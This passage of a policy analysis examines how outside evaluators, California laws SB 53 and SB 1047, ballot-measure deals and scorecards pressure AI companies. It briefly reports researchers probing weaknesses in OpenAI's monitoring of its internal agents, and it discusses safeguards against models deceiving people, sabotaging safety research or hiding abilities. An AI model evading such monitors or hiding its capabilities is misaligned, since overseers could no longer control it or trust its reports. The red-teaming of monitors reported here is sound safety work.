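Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it would keep the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text. Reuters had seen one contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The contract supports part of the evaluators' concern but doesn't show what either company was asking for in October.

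METR's terms improved quickly. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

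| Level of access | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication | Known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for one narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can challenge | – |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to the second level | METR |

Anthropic keeps discretion over what SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, can publish about the company's risk reports. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of an earlier report, but it still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its next review. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that.

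It is hard to say why Anthropic changed its position. More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Amodei had also made a public promise that would have been embarrassing to break. Reuters' reporting is a less likely cause, because a source said talks had already shifted by 8 October, before the article appeared, though Anthropic may have known by then that journalists were asking questions.

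Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits METR's daily work better than its authority, because a bank cannot remove its inspectors, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement Anthropic chose to make. In September's White House accord, leading AI companies committed to independent evaluation, but the accord is voluntary and did not specify how the reviews should work.

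The choice of evaluator also matters. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's own proposal for federal law would require at least one evaluator without financial ties to the developer, and a system for assigning evaluators so that companies could not shop for a lenient one. Accenture would have difficulty meeting these requirements. METR comes closer because it takes no fee, but Anthropic still chose it directly instead of having it assigned.

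The most informative evidence will be how companies respond to unwelcome findings. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. If OpenAI fixes them promptly, the evaluators will have made the company safer without delaying anything. In 2025 METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, along with how OpenAI had followed up. Outsiders could measure evaluators' influence much better if every review included such a record.

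### Sponsoring a bill and losing the first time

Campaign groups can push for laws, which companies must follow even if they refuse to work with evaluators. Encode AI, the three-person group that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, was one of the sponsors of California's SB 53, meaning that it promoted the bill and organised support for it. Senator Scott Wiener took the bill through the legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect the following January.

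California's AI safety law requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework explaining how they will prevent catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the law defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also bars companies from misleading the public about their compliance. Each company writes its own framework, so the law itself sets few safety standards.

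The year before, Encode had also co-sponsored SB 1047, a more demanding Wiener bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after most of a year's campaigning. He then asked a group of experts for advice on a different approach. One of its leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. SB 53 concentrated on disclosure and left out the shutdown and audit requirements.

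Encode sponsored SB 53, but the public record doesn't show that the law would have failed without it. Wiener had already written a stronger bill, the governor's experts had recommended more transparency, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply with California's rules by following federal or European ones. It also subpoenaed Encode for documents about SB 53, which suggests that its lawyers thought the group's role was worth knowing about. Wiener's records of who drafted which clause would be better evidence of Encode's influence than anything Encode or OpenAI says now.

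After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to Newsom calling for shutdown controls and independent audits under SB 53, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Two years earlier, it had opposed the vetoed bill, which contained both. The attack and the investigations that followed probably explain this change far better than lobbying does. Still, a failed campaign can leave behind a detailed proposal that officials and companies can use when they suddenly need one.

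The AI industry can spend far more on politics than small nonprofits can. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. If Encode's three employees cost $200,000 each, that is over 160 times their yearly cost. Leading the Future appeared only weeks before SB 53 passed and was preparing for the 2026 elections, so the bill's passage is not a fair test of money against persuasion. Some industry money also supports the other side, including Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action, which favours more regulation.

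### Common Sense Media and the threat of a public vote

Common Sense Media, a children's charity much larger than Encode, sponsored a bill to restrict companion chatbots for children. Newsom vetoed that bill too, in October 2025, and the charity then proposed a ballot measure on children and AI.

A ballot measure is a stronger threat than a bill because the governor cannot veto it, and legislators usually cannot rewrite it once voters have approved it. A company facing a measure has to negotiate or pay for a statewide campaign, in this case against a children's charity. California also lets proponents withdraw a measure before it qualifies for the ballot, so they can trade it for something else. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, used this method to get the state's consumer privacy law passed in 2018.

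OpenAI filed a rival to Common Sense's measure in December 2025. The next month the two agreed on a joint measure, and OpenAI pledged $10 million to support it. The joint measure included age checks, parental controls, independent safety audits and limits on advertising aimed at children.

| | Common Sense Media | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it gained | A company's money and public support for new rules | A text it had helped to write |
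| What it gave up | Its own draft | Its rival draft, and opposition to independent audits for child safety |

OpenAI filed its measure only after Common Sense had acted, which suggests that the threat worked. But the two organisations had been partners since January 2024 on guidance about AI for families and schools, so they might have reached some agreement anyway. Common Sense could point to concessions it won before anyone had voted, though a critic could answer that OpenAI had turned an opponent's measure into one it was content to pay for. Judging between these views would require comparing the three drafts clause by clause, especially the terms on who could sue and which chatbots the rules would cover, because those terms determine how much a company might have to pay.

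### Scorecards

Watchdogs also try to influence companies by publishing what the companies promise and what they do. A scorecard gives each company a grade, which is easy for journalists to report and for employees to argue about. A company that ignores a bad grade loses some reputation, but the watchdog can't fine it or stop it from releasing a model.

It is very hard to find a change in a company's behaviour that a scorecard clearly caused. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that a congressional committee is investigating OpenAI, that ten state attorneys general have raised Altman's business dealings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. These officials were already at work when the scorecard appeared. It collected their concerns and may have helped spread them, but it did not start them.

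A narrower complaint allows a better before-and-after comparison. In May 2025 the Midas Project pointed out that Elon Musk's company xAI had missed its own deadline for a final safety policy. xAI published one in August, but in the meantime it had signed the safety chapter of the European code of practice, which calls for such a document. The complaint may have brought the policy forward by a few weeks, or made no difference.

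### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 gave the Midas Project a stronger argument. Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy mainly risked criticism, but now it could also be breaking the law. In February, days after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by violating its own safety policy.

OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI answered that these safeguards apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability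 in the model.

Nolan reported that OpenAI, in its reply, admitted that the wording of its own policy was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on approximate ones. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international comparisons of how well AI completes tasks by itself. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and thought they were unambiguous. He has relevant legal expertise, but he is not an independent judge, because Encode is a critic of OpenAI.

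No authority has publicly settled the dispute. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something that "some have claimed". Because the dispute depends on what the model could do, a test of its autonomy by an outside evaluator before release would have been more useful than either side's reading of the policy.

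The possible penalty is also small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, which is about what OpenAI lost every 12 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A finding, shortly before OpenAI listed its shares, that it had broken a safety law would probably worry the company more than the fine, but only the attorney general can bring a case under the law.

In May 2026, after the complaint, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, the narrower document that California can enforce. This was not the change the Midas Project wanted. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The older policy commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations and safeguard testing, while under the new one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also omits the earlier commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches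 a critical level of capability.

The timing does not prove that the complaint caused this, because OpenAI needed a document for European regulators anyway. But if a state can punish a company for breaking promises that the company writes itself, the company has an incentive to promise less. Watchdogs could test this by comparing the companies' enforceable frameworks with their earlier voluntary ones. If companies that nobody had accused also weakened theirs, the law's design would be a better explanation than the complaint, and the remedy would be to write minimum standards into the law.
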